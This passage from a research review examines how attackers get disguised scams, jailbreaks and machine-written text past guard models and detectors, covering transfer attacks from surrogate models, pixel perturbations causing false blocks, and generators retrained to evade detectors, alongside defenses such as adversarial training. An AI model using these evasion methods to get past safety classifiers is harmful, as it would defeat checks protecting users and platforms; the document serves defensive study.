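Lv and colleagues tested the models with twelve existing attack methods on three public text collections. Some methods use the weights, while others only change words or rewrite sentences. The table gives the average share of disguised texts that each model classified correctly.

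| Collection | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 3, repaired | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 2, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 5% | 95% |
| XSTest | 2% | 92% | 15% | 84% |
| AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 1% | 78% |

The improvement is large, but the test favored the repair. Lv and colleagues trained the added parts on 600 texts from the same three collections, half of them disguised by the same broad types of attack. They don't say whether they ran the attacks again on the repaired models or reused texts that had fooled the originals. If they reused them, the results show only that the repaired models catch disguises that worked on the original models. The repaired Llama Guard 3 did worst against two methods that rewrite whole sentences, catching 66% and 73% of those texts in AdvBench. Of the twelve methods, sentence rewriting is also the closest to what the attacker did in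 Alibaba's test.

The repair also lowered accuracy on undisguised text, from 100% to 92% for Llama Guard 3 and to 94% for Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 3 started with a perfect score partly because its own verdict helped determine the correct labels. Lv and colleagues don't separate missed harmful texts from false alarms, but if the repaired Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 8% of legitimate messages, that would be about 79,000 of the 990,000 sent each day on the hypothetical platform.

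A convincing test would give the attacker the repaired model and let them restart the search. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for twelve published defenses of chatbots and AI agents in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although attack success rates in the original evaluations had been near zero for most of the twelve. Gamma-Guard has not yet been tested this way, so it is better evidence that known disguises are easy to patch than that guard models can withstand an attacker who has their weights.

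### Making harmless images get flagged

Attackers can also use a guard model's weights to cause false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight guard models that judge pictures together with text. In its scenario, an attacker, perhaps a competitor of the service, posts slightly altered photographs of landscapes or pets online. When ordinary users download the photographs and ask the service to edit or describe them, the guard model blocks the requests.

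The researchers took 100 everyday photographs from each of two public collections. They used each guard model's weights to calculate small pixel changes that would make the model classify a photograph as unsafe. They then paired the photographs with realistic requests they hadn't prepared the attack for, since an attacker can't know what users will ask. On one collection, the four models flagged between 75.6% and 85.9% of the altered photographs, compared with less than 1% of the originals. When the researchers targeted a specific category, either violent crimes or sex-related crimes, Llama Guard 3 Vision assigned the photographs to that category in about 80% of cases. A platform that suspends accounts for serious violations could therefore punish people for sharing everyday photographs.

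The altered photographs fooled other guard models only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute these low rates to differences in the part of each model that turns a picture into numbers. Disguised posts transferred much better in Alibaba's test, probably because all the classifiers had trouble recovering their meaning, while the pixel changes exploited peculiarities of a single model. Access to the exact weights therefore seems to matter much more for altering photographs than for rewriting posts. Using an unrelated private model instead of an unchanged published one would largely protect an operator from the photograph attack.

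The researchers didn't test the case in between, a published model that the operator has fine-tuned in private. If the fine-tuning left the image-reading part unchanged, the attack might well still work. They did test whether simple processing of the pictures would remove the attack's changes. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, with smaller pixel changes, compressing the pictures lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and blurring or smoothing them lowered it to between 61% and 67%.

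## Attacks prepared on one model and tried on another

An attacker who can't get a private classifier's weights can still disguise a message by testing it on a surrogate, such as a similar open model, and submit only the finished version. The operator then sees a handful of submissions instead of hundreds. How much it helps to keep the weights private depends on how often these messages also get past the real classifier, and on how much that rate rises when the surrogate is more like it.

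### Why disguises carry over

Separately built classifiers often make the same mistakes, partly because their base models learned from much the same internet text. Operators who fine-tune these models to catch scams also use similar examples. If two classifiers rely on the same cue, removing it from a message lowers both scores.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case. One classifier turns a message x into a list of internal numbers φ(x) and computes its score as a weighted sum, w · φ(x). A second classifier stores the same information in a different form and has weights that compensate, so it gives each message the same score as the first.

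For example, suppose classifier A stores a measure of urgency, u, and a measure of how directly the message asks for money, m, and adds them to get its score. Classifier B stores u + m and u − m, and uses only the first as its score. A scammer who makes the message sound less urgent lowers both scores equally. But lowering the second stored number by 1 inside each classifier would lower A's score by 1 and leave B's unchanged.

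Gupta and colleagues also work out what happens when one classifier's internal numbers are a random rotation of the other's. A change made directly to the original classifier's internal numbers is then as likely to move the other classifier's score the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect on the other classifier is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the original, where H is how many internal numbers there are. If H is 4,096, that is 1.2%.

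Spammers can only send text, so their disguises are the kind that transfers to other models. Altered pictures may transfer less well. Many models that read both text and pictures have a separate part that turns the picture into numbers and feeds them to the language model. Gupta and colleagues argue that altering the picture therefore resembles tampering with the language model's internal numbers. That would help explain why the altered photographs in the previous section almost never fooled other guard models, while about half of the rewritten posts in Alibaba's test got past other classifiers.

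The proof assumes that the two classifiers agree on every message, which real ones never do. Gupta and colleagues prepared text attacks on pairs of models and tried them on 14 others. A single attack's success rate could range from 0% to 100% depending on the target. They found some evidence that attacks transferred better between models built on the same language model.

### Strength and similarity

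In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied why some attacks transfer between models and others don't. They tested 20 open-weight chat models, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, on the same 10,329 attempts to get around safety training, and collected ten answers to each attempt from every model. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. An attempt's strength on a model was the average grade of its ten answers. An attempt succeeded on a target model if the best of the ten answers scored at least 0.5.

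The similarity of two models was measured with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, each model has a list of the 100 other prompts that it represents most similarly. The similarity score is the number of prompts on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one of them. If the two lists for every prompt had 50 prompts in common, the score would be 50/150, or 0.33.

The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones, so an operator can't rely on an unusual model for protection. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

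Angell and colleagues also trained some models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. Each imitator became more similar to the model it imitated, and attacks prepared on the imitator then transferred better. This is evidence that similarity causes transfer rather than merely accompanying it. The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, attributes transfer more to the way models represent text in general than to incidental flaws.

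A made-up example shows why the strength of the disguise and the similarity of the models both matter. Suppose a disguise brings a message's score on the surrogate to either 0.1 or 1 below the threshold. The target has the same threshold, but its score differs from the surrogate's by a normally distributed random amount with mean zero. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a close surrogate and 2 for a distant one.

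| Disguise | Chance of passing the target, close surrogate | Chance of passing the target, distant surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Barely passes the surrogate | 58% | 52% |
| Comfortably passes the surrogate | 98% | 69% |

A close surrogate helps the attacker much more only when the disguise is strong. The example favors the attacker, because a disguise found by searching on the surrogate partly exploits mistakes that only the surrogate makes, so the target's score would tend to be higher than the surrogate's.

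Angell and colleagues measure transfer by AUROC, which is how well an attempt's strength on the surrogate model ranks successes above failures on the target. If only five attempts in 10,000 succeeded against the target, and they were the five strongest on the surrogate, the AUROC would be perfect even though the target had stopped nearly all of them. So the study is better at showing which disguises transfer than how many do.

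Experiments on text classifiers are mostly older and use smaller models, and they generally found weaker transfer. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), concluded that text attacks are much less effective against a different kind of model trained on different data. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) found that attacks consistently transferred better within one type of model than between types. Classifiers built on BERT resisted attacks prepared on other types of model better than other classifiers did, apparently because they spread their attention over more words. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), transfer was moderate, and attacks prepared on the most accurate model transferred best. If that still holds, each more capable open model also gives attackers a better surrogate.

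### A public base model and its private fine-tune

For a bank or a mail provider, the most important case is a public model that it has privately fine-tuned on its own messages. *Threats to Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), another survey, reports that attacks transfer more often between models built on the same base, which fits the findings on similarity.

*To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (Pal and Tople, 2020) tested a similar kind of attack on classifiers of film reviews and fake news. The attacker had the public base model but not the finished classifier's weights or training data, and could send the classifier a limited number of queries, which returned probabilities. Against a fake-news detector built on BERT, one attack cut the detection of fake articles by 39%, and another caused the detector to label 78% of real articles as fake. Fine-tuning the base model, rather than leaving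 it fixed, didn't stop the attacks.

Pal and Tople conclude that building on a public model makes a classifier easier to fool. They base this on a comparison with earlier attacks on classifiers built in other ways, and their attacker also had feedback from the target, so the experiment doesn't isolate how much knowing the public model helped. It does show that a modest number of queries can be enough to disguise many messages, because the number their attacker needed for one type of classifier didn't grow with the number of messages.

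In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of hiding fine-tuned weights, though with chatbots. They fine-tuned each of eight public chat models on five ordinary tasks, including programming and arithmetic, then measured how often various attacks got past the safety training. Averaged over the eight models, one older method succeeded 50% of the time when the attacker had the fine-tuned model's weights and 22% when the attacker had only the public base model. For another older method, the rates were 60% and 37%. The targets and harmful requests were the same in both cases, so the difference is a fair estimate of how much hiding the fine-tuned weights reduced the success of those methods.

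But a newer method, which Tan and colleagues designed for attackers who have only the base model, succeeded 76% of the time. It usually worked best when they prepared it on the matching base model, but many attacks prepared on an unrelated one still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Hiding the fine-tuned weights therefore gave real protection against older attacks but much less against this one.

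There is good reason to doubt that these rates apply to fraud filters. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the models to program or do arithmetic, not to decide when to refuse a request, so the models presumably kept most of the base model's safety behavior, along with its flaws. A bank that fine-tunes a model on fraud reports changes the judgment the attacker is trying to manipulate, so attacks prepared on the base model could transfer considerably less often.

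One of their checks suggests that the reduction might be small. When they added harmful requests and refusals to the fine-tuning data, the newer method's average success rate on four model families fell only from 75% to 65%. Attacks succeeded about as often against models fine-tuned with LoRA, which NVIDIA used for its guard model, as against fully fine-tuned ones. But mixing safety examples into other training changes a model less than training it on thousands of labeled scams, so the reduction might be larger for a scam classifier.

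Nobody appears to have published this comparison for spam, fraud or platform moderation, though it would not be hard to run. An operator could fine-tune one public model on increasing amounts of private mail, then prepare disguises on the base model, on another fine-tune of it and on an unrelated model. Each disguise would get the same number of tries against the private filter, at the same false-positive rate. The operator would also need to count how many messages pass undisguised.

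### Keeping close relatives private

In *STACK*, a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a chatbot guarded by two classifiers. They succeeded on 71% of very harmful requests when the attacker could see which part of the system had blocked each attempt, and on 33% when the attacker had prepared only on a different open model. Both attacks had the same target and used 40 rephrasings of each request. But preparing the attack with feedback took 507 GPU-hours, compared with 15 for the other, which probably widened the gap. The researchers also chose the transferred attack partly by checking candidates against parts of the target, which probably narrowed it. The 38-point difference is therefore only a rough guide to how much feedback helps.

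McKenzie and colleagues advise developers against exposing a deployed classifier or its "close siblings" through open-weight releases or public moderation services. They also suggest fine-tuning classifiers on private data or building them on a base model that isn't public. They consider transfer attacks harder to prevent than attacks that rely on feedback, which an operator can hinder by making every refusal look alike.

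The advice is sensible, but the study didn't test it. The 33% transfer rate came from a surrogate built on Alibaba's Qwen3, while the target classifiers were built on Google's Gemma 2 and had more elaborate instructions, so the attacker needed neither a close relative of the target nor its instructions. Withholding a classifier's relatives may keep the transfer rate from rising well above that level, but attackers can still use every other open model.

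The advice would be easiest to follow for companies that train their own models. Google, for example, could publish a guard model for others and run its own services on an unrelated one. A regional bank can't train a base model from scratch, but it can fine-tune a public one on private data. That part of the advice has the least direct evidence behind it.

Operators might lose less than expected if makers stopped publishing guard models. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose Gemma 2 model, given instructions and a few examples, did better overall than ShieldGemma, which Google fine-tuned from the same base. They set both models to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far too many for a mail filter, so the ranking might change at a realistic threshold. If the ranking held, an operator could do without a guard model, but attackers could still download the general model it used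 instead.

Tan and colleagues propose another way to make a private fine-tune's weights differ from those of its public base. Before fine-tuning, the operator secretly rearranges and rescales the model's weights without changing any of its answers. Across four model families, this cut the average success rate of their newer attack from 75% to 25%, with no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

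That result is surprising given Gupta and colleagues' proof. Right after the rearrangement, the model gives the same answer to every text as the original, so any text that fooled the original must fool it too. The protection can only come from the fine-tuning that follows, which may take a different course from the new starting point. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the protected model could undo much of the change. The method is worth trying on a spam filter, but an operator shouldn't depend on it until other researchers have repeated the result.

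### Where transfer was weak

Some private classifiers have held up fairly well. In *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a filter that examines screenshots of web pages and blocks pages generated or altered to mislead AI systems. They assumed that the attacker knew what kind of model the filter was but didn't have its weights, and so prepared changes on three other image models. Of the altered pages, 19.6% got past the filter, and 8.4% got past it and also misled the detector behind it. The lower figure is more useful because a change that hides a manipulation from the filter can also stop the manipulation from working.

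The filter was a fine-tuned version of EfficientNet, a public image model, but none of the three surrogates was an EfficientNet, so the attacker missed the most obvious way to match the filter more closely. Attacks using the filter's actual weights were outside the study's scope. In an easier test on pages generated from scratch, the filter misclassified about 10% of pages overall, so a platform would need a more accurate version before using it on ordinary traffic. Because the attacks altered pictures, they provide little evidence about whether a reworded scam would transfer.

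Even a low transfer rate can be enough for a bulk sender. If each of ten prepared disguises had an independent 20% chance of passing, the sender would have an 89% chance that at least one did. The sender could find out which one by sending all ten to a test account at the same mail provider, then use it for the whole campaign. The operator has less chance to notice ten submissions than the 78 tests in the earlier example of a sender with no surrogate. A low transfer rate protects better against a fraudster who gets only one chance.

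A surrogate can also help an attacker who has access to the target. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* that attackers could succeed more often against closed detectors by first analyzing their text offline with an open model.

Keeping a classifier's weights secret doesn't make it completely private. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) queried three commercial chatbots to build approximations of the chatbots' safeguards. These matched the rules more than 92% of the time and cost less than $85 each in fees.

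## Text generators trained to get past a detector

An attacker who has the weights of a writing model can retrain it so that most of what it writes gets past a detector, instead of disguising messages one at a time. The model writes a batch of texts, the detector scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write texts like those the detector scored as least suspicious. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a reward, here based on the detector's score. The attacker only has to do this search during training. Afterward the model can write each message in one attempt, without using the detector.

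The model can drift into repetition or nonsense that happens to score well, because the detector's score doesn't measure the quality of the writing. Researchers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A weaker penalty lets the model evade detection better but tends to make its writing worse.

Most of this research targets detectors that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is harmful. A review site might use one against fake reviews, and a mail provider against bulk spam, because a language model can produce thousands of messages that share little wording. These detectors are also convenient to study because many are free to download or cheap to query, and they usually return a detailed score. Researchers also know which texts a machine wrote, whereas people can disagree about whether a post is abusive. In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing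 via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) list online reviews among the kinds of text in existing test collections. But the main experiments use mostly essays, news, stories and general web text, so their results are only indirect evidence about reviews and spam.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, retrained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 against each of ten detectors, six open and four commercial. One was OpenAI's 2019 detector, built on a small language model called RoBERTa. Less than a day of training lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. With a weaker penalty for diverging from the original model, the AUROC fell to about 0.3, so the detector usually rated machine-written text as more human than text by people.

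Some of this evasion carried over to detectors that the researchers hadn't used in training. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55 for a smaller OpenAI detector of the same type, and from 0.99 to 0.69 for Originality, a commercial detector that also uses a RoBERTa-like model. Two open detectors that work differently, by rewording a text slightly and measuring how its probability changes, did as well as before. The paper's introduction gives an average fall of 0.15 for commercial detectors, but the figures in its results give an average of 0.075. All of that fall comes from Originality, since the small changes in the other three commercial detectors cancel out.

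Training a generator against the detectors that were easiest to fool did little to help it fool others. Training against Winston, another commercial detector, lowered Winston's AUROC to 0.20 but slightly raised the median AUROC across the detectors in that test.

For an operator, the catch rate at a low false-positive rate matters more than AUROC. In a test on creative writing, the detector Originality caught 89% of an open chat model's stories at a 1% false-positive rate. That fell to 32% after about two hours of retraining the model to evade detection, and to 23% after a second round. Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high. Nicks and colleagues mention that Vanderbilt University disabled its detector because of it.

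Nicks and colleagues could train a model to evade a commercial detector without access to the detector's weights. They needed about 10,000 texts scored by the detector, which typically cost less than $150 at commercial prices. They also had to retrain the model that writes the text. This is easiest with open weights, though they point out that OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune ChatGPT.

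Longer texts didn't help the detector much against a model retrained to evade detection. When the researchers doubled the length of each text, the AUROC of OpenAI's detector rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for the original model but only from 0.63 to 0.67 for the retrained one. An operator who wants to offset weak evidence by gathering more text from each sender would therefore need a detector that the sender hadn't trained against.

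### A shared task with unseen detectors

A contest at CLEF, a European conference that organizes shared evaluations, tested how well such training works against detectors that the attacker has never seen. In the contest, described in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), one group of teams builds detectors and another tries to produce machine-written text that gets past them. The rules in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) require detectors to judge each text by itself, so they can't look for similarities between texts as a mail provider would.

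Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, retrained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, for the contest. They didn't have the official detectors, so they trained it against their own version of one of the best detectors from 2025. The original Llama model got one of 66 texts past this practice detector (1.5%), and the retrained model got 65 past it (98.5%). These figures allow up to ten attempts per text, with the practice detector used to pick the best one, which an attacker could also do in private. With one attempt per text, the retrained model succeeded 59.1% of the time.

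Against the contest's unseen detectors, the retrained model came sixth with a score of 0.320, and a version trained in a different way came seventh with 0.338. Lower scores mean better evasion, and the top ten ranged from 0.144 to 0.926. The score isn't simply the share of texts caught, so it can't be compared directly with the 98.5%. The top ten don't include the original Llama model, so the results don't show how much the retraining helped. Still, the retrained model didn't repeat its near-perfect practice result in the contest.

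Several entries did better without any retraining. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, report that their team took the first five places by giving existing models instructions on how to write. Four of the five scores ranged from 0.144 to 0.211, and the fifth, 0.308, came from an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. So a larger open model with suitable instructions did about as well as a small one trained for the task.

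### Rewriters trained against several detectors

In *StealthRL*, released in February 2026, Ranganath and Ramesh had more success against detectors not used in training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter open model to reword machine-written text, using two detectors for the reward and keeping two others for testing. The model then reworded 14,656 machine-written texts once each, and they set every detector's threshold to flag 1% of 15,310 human texts.

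| Detector | Used in training? | Caught, original text | Caught, ordinary rewording | Caught, trained rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |

MAGE's drop in performance is more worrying for an operator, because the other three detectors were already missing most machine-written text. Binoculars did as badly as the detectors used in training, possibly because it works somewhat like Fast-DetectGPT. Both measure how predictable a text is to a language model.

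Binoculars' AUROC on the reworded texts was 0.055, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the rewording usually made them score as more human than text written by people. An operator who knew this could also flag texts with unusually human scores, though the attacker could then retrain to aim for an ordinary score. Ranganath and Ramesh didn't test this or any other defense.

Their reworded texts lost a lot of meaning. An automatic check of whether the original and reworded texts implied each other gave an average score of 0.32 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for ordinary rewording. A language model graded the writing 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8. If an attack counts as successful only when the meaning survives, the reported success rate of 97.6% is too high.

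In a June 2026 study, Wang, Shen and colleagues tried to preserve more of the meaning by requiring the reworded texts to stay above a minimum average similarity to the originals while training against MAGE. With this requirement, 72.5% of the texts got past MAGE at its default threshold. Without it, 89.5% did, but average similarity fell below the minimum. At a stricter threshold that flags only 1% of human text, the two rates were 95.7% and 99.5%. The requirement therefore reduced the attacker's success rate by only 3.8 percentage points at the kind of threshold an operator might use.

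They also tested the texts on four detectors they hadn't used in training, and ran StealthRL on the same originals. The table shows the share of texts that got past each detector at a fixed threshold. False-positive rates at these thresholds may differ between detectors.

| Detector | Original text | Ordinary rewording | Trained against MAGE, similarity required | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
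| MAGE | 1% | 3% | 73% | 2% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 32% | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 36% | 1% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% | 99% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% | 100% |

Rewording of any kind accounted for much of the apparent transfer to Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, and training added another 17 to 18 percentage points. RADAR, which was trained on text reworded to fool it, resisted best. It caught 99% of StealthRL's texts but only 72% of the originals, so StealthRL's rewording made the texts easier for RADAR to detect.

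However, RADAR did much worse when it was the target. Wang, Shen and colleagues trained a second rewriter against it, using a different collection of texts, and 95% of the rewritten texts got past it. On that collection, 44% of the original texts got past RADAR without any rewriting, and 72% did after ordinary rewording. RADAR had resisted the first rewriter partly because that rewriter was trained against a different detector.

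### Whether worse writing matters to a spammer

Tommasel and Rodriguez's retrained model evaded its practice detector by writing shorter, simpler text. The average length fell from 551 words to 374, the vocabulary became less varied, and a standard readability score, where higher means easier to read, rose from 42 to 53. Repeated three-word phrases became more than twice as common. In the 2024 experiments, human readers who compared pairs of texts preferred the one from the original Llama 2 over the one from a version trained against Originality 61% of the time.

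A student handing in an essay might worry about clumsy wording or lost details, but many spammers wouldn't. Fake reviews and scam messages are often short and simple. A slightly clumsy review can still raise a product's rating, and a spammer can add the link or telephone number after the model has written the rest. Lost details matter more in a scam message to a company's accountant, because it has to name the right supplier, invoice and amount. A fraudster writing only a few such messages could correct them by hand.

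Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Humanizing the Machine* that a small retrained model could help a much larger one evade detectors while largely preserving the quality of the larger model's writing.

Repetition could be a bigger problem for a bulk sender than poor style. The model's choice of words became more predictable as Tommasel and Rodriguez trained it. Its messages might therefore grow more alike, which would let a mail provider match them across accounts. The contest's rules barred such comparisons, and the other experiments also scored texts individually, so these tests probably underestimate what a large provider could do against a campaign.

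### Retraining, combining and hiding detectors

Defenders can also retrain their detectors, which works well against disguises they have already seen. Galat and Rizoiu fine-tuned a detector on human writing and 1,320 machine-written texts, most of them disguised by methods from the 2025 contest. The winning method got 57% to 99% of texts past an ordinary detector, depending on which model wrote them, but only 1% to 3% past the retrained one. Another version, trained on related disguises but not on the winning method, let through 1.5%.

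The retrained detector flagged up to 4% of human text. That rate is far too high for blocking mail, so the detector would be more useful for choosing which accounts to examine.

Retraining did much less against new disguises. Galat and Rizoiu developed one that got past a retrained detector 80% of the time. They then added about 1,000 human-written passages in a similar style to the training data, expecting the detector to learn to tell real examples from imitations, but the disguise's success rate rose to 85%. The added passages may have taught the detector to treat the whole style as human.

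A fix also has to be applied to the detectors in use. An entry whose name matches the winning method of 2025 came third in the 2026 contest, with a score of 0.197. If the entry did use that method, the contest's detectors still had trouble with a disguise that had almost stopped working after one round of retraining in Galat and Rizoiu's experiment.

Combining detectors with different training covered many of these gaps. The retrained detector missed most texts in the new disguise, but three detectors trained only on the contest's public data from 2025 let through an average of 19% of them. Another disguise got past those three 93% of the time but never got past the retrained detector. Flagging a text whenever either kind of detector flagged it would have caught most texts in both disguises. This approach also produces more false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 1% of legitimate messages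 flag up to 2% between them, unless the operator raises both thresholds and accepts a lower catch rate.

Wang, Shen and colleagues' results suggest a similar benefit. On the collection used for the second rewriter, the version trained against RADAR got past MAGE 19% of the time, so at most 19% of its texts could have got past both detectors. The version trained against MAGE got past MAGE 86% of the time and RADAR 65%, so the pair would have stopped at least 35% of its texts. The researchers didn't test the detectors as a pair, so these limits are calculated from the separate results.

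An attacker who knows which detectors the operator has combined can train a generator to get past all of them, or search for text that does. StealthRL simultaneously got past both detectors used in its training. Galat and Rizoiu eventually found a way to disguise text that got past the retrained detector 65% of the time and each of the three others at least 97% of the time. By choosing among many candidates, they also found a text for 17 of 20 topics that all eight detectors in a larger group rated as more likely human than machine-written.

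Keeping one detector private would make this search harder, but the protection depends on how different the private detector is. Among detectors that the attackers hadn't trained against, Binoculars caught almost none of StealthRL's texts and RADAR caught nearly all. A platform might do best to train a detector on its own material. Wang, Shen and colleagues used reworded peer reviews to attack a detector trained on academic peer reviews. It kept more of its ability to tell human and machine text apart than the general detectors did, although more of the texts still got past its threshold. All these detectors belonged to researchers or were available to the public, so the results are only indirect evidence about a company's secret detector.

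Nicks and colleagues also suggest hindering training by letting only trusted users query a detector, or by returning a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score, but they tested neither method. Both would be inconvenient for a company that sells detection to teachers, who want to know how confident the detector is. Mail providers already give spammers something close to a yes-or-no verdict, since spammers normally see at most whether a message arrived. Spammers could still train on those verdicts, but they would need more messages and accounts.

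### Detecting a machine and detecting a scam

Even if a text generator evades a detector of machine-written text, its messages may still ask the reader to pay an unfamiliar account or enter a password on a fake website. A fraud classifier can flag such a request whether a person or a machine wrote it, so the success rates in these experiments don't show how many scams would get past this kind of classifier.

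They are also weak evidence of how much an operator loses when authorship detection fails. Suppose that language models write 80% of the 10,000 daily scams on the hypothetical platform and 30% of the 990,000 legitimate messages. A perfect authorship detector would flag 8,000 scams and 297,000 legitimate messages, or about 37 legitimate messages for every scam. An operator couldn't block messages on that basis, so a scammer who evades the detector deprives the operator of only a weak clue.

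Fake reviews, by contrast, don't have to ask the reader for anything. A fake restaurant review can contain only ordinary praise, and it is harmful because no customer wrote it. If the generator has been trained to hide signs of machine writing, the text may contain no other evidence that the review is fake. The platform would then have to check whether the reviewer bought anything, how old the account is, and whether many accounts praised the same business in the same week.

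An attacker could try the same kind of training against a fraud classifier, but the reward would be harder to design. If the generator is rewarded only for a low fraud score, it can succeed by writing harmless messages, such as birthday greetings. The attacker also needs to measure whether the message would still persuade someone to pay. Wang, Shen and colleagues' approach could keep the message similar to an original scam, but similarity is a poor substitute for that measure because a small change can remove the account number or make the request unconvincing. Replies and payments from a real campaign would be better feedback, but they would come slowly, and while the classifier's operator was also watching.

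This difficulty doesn't make fraud classifiers safe. In Alibaba's test, an attacker that checked whether the harmful meaning survived still got most gambling and fraud posts past leading models, without retraining anything. A trained generator might do the same with less computation, since it wouldn't have to search again for every message. The training experiments described here don't settle this, because they all used detectors of machine authorship and none measured whether readers would fall for the result.

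## What each side gains from open weights and more computing power

Retraining a classifier on a known disguise usually stops that disguise from working, and the attacker then looks for another. Who comes out ahead after many rounds depends partly on how much computing power each side needs per round. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* for classifiers built on open-weight models, including one for email spam. Their strongest attacker had the classifier's weights, so the experiment comes closer than most to testing the argument that defenders will win because they have more computing power.

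### Rounds of attack and retraining

Howe and colleagues used two families of models, Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Pythia, which was made for research, comes in ten sizes, which had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers. The Qwen2.5 models had from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task, such as recognizing spam or judging whether a film review was positive or a chatbot's answer was harmless. Every spam classifier was right on at least 98% of unaltered emails.

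The attacks added a short string of text to the end of each message, leaving the original unchanged. The strongest attack used the weights to search for a separate string for each message. Two weaker attacks needed only the classifier's outputs. The attack success rate counts only messages that the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack, so it leaves out spam that would have passed anyway.

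Without special training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the white-box attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, it fooled a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters more often than one with 124 million, and size didn't help Qwen2.5 on spam either. The attacker's success rose smoothly with the computing power used for the search.

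The researchers then tried adversarial training, which means training a classifier on examples disguised to fool it. In each round they disguised 200 more messages to fool the current version of the classifier and added the results to a pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary messages. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and the protection held against a stronger version of the same attack.

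This training also took little computing power. For one Pythia spam classifier, it used 0.001% of the computing needed to train the original model. Afterward, an attack that had succeeded about half the time succeeded less than 10% of the time. Private fine-tuning had made almost no difference in Alibaba's test, but the training posts there didn't include any of the attacker's rewrites.

Accuracy on unaltered messages usually stayed the same or improved, but even a small drop in accuracy can mean many more false alarms for a mail provider. In a test set that is half spam, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3% lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. On the hypothetical platform with 990,000 legitimate messages a day, the same rise would mean 1,980 more false alarms each day.

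### When both sides double their budgets

The offense-defense balance is how easy attacking is relative to defending as both sides use more resources. To measure it, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing power an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate against Pythia spam classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted the attacker's computing power against the amount of adversarial training on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line for each model size.

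If a line has slope s, multiplying the defender's training computing power by k multiplies the computing power the attacker needs by kˢ. With a slope of 1, the attacker has to double their computing power whenever the defender does. Every slope in the study was below 1, so the attacker could keep up with a doubling by using less than twice as much, and if both sides doubled, the attack success rate would rise.

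The slopes in this table are chosen for illustration.

| Slope | Attacker's increase needed when the defender doubles | Defender's increase needed when the attacker spends ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 10,000 times |

The slope describes how fast each side's costs grow, not how large they are, so a slope below 1 doesn't mean that the attacker wins. Suppose a provider spends $1,000 on adversarial training, and an attacker then needs $1 of computing per message for a 2% success rate. With a slope of 0.5, raising the training budget to $100,000 raises the attacker's cost to $10 per message. At a 2% success rate, about one message in 50 gets through, so each success costs the attacker about $500.

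A fraudster who writes a different message for every victim might find $500 too much, but a bulk spammer wouldn't, because he can send one working disguise to a million people. The provider pays for training only once per version of the classifier, and that training covers every message it receives. Zuckerberg's argument could therefore still hold for a provider that outspends its attackers by a very wide margin, but the margin has to keep widening as attackers get more computing power.

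### Whether larger models would tip the balance

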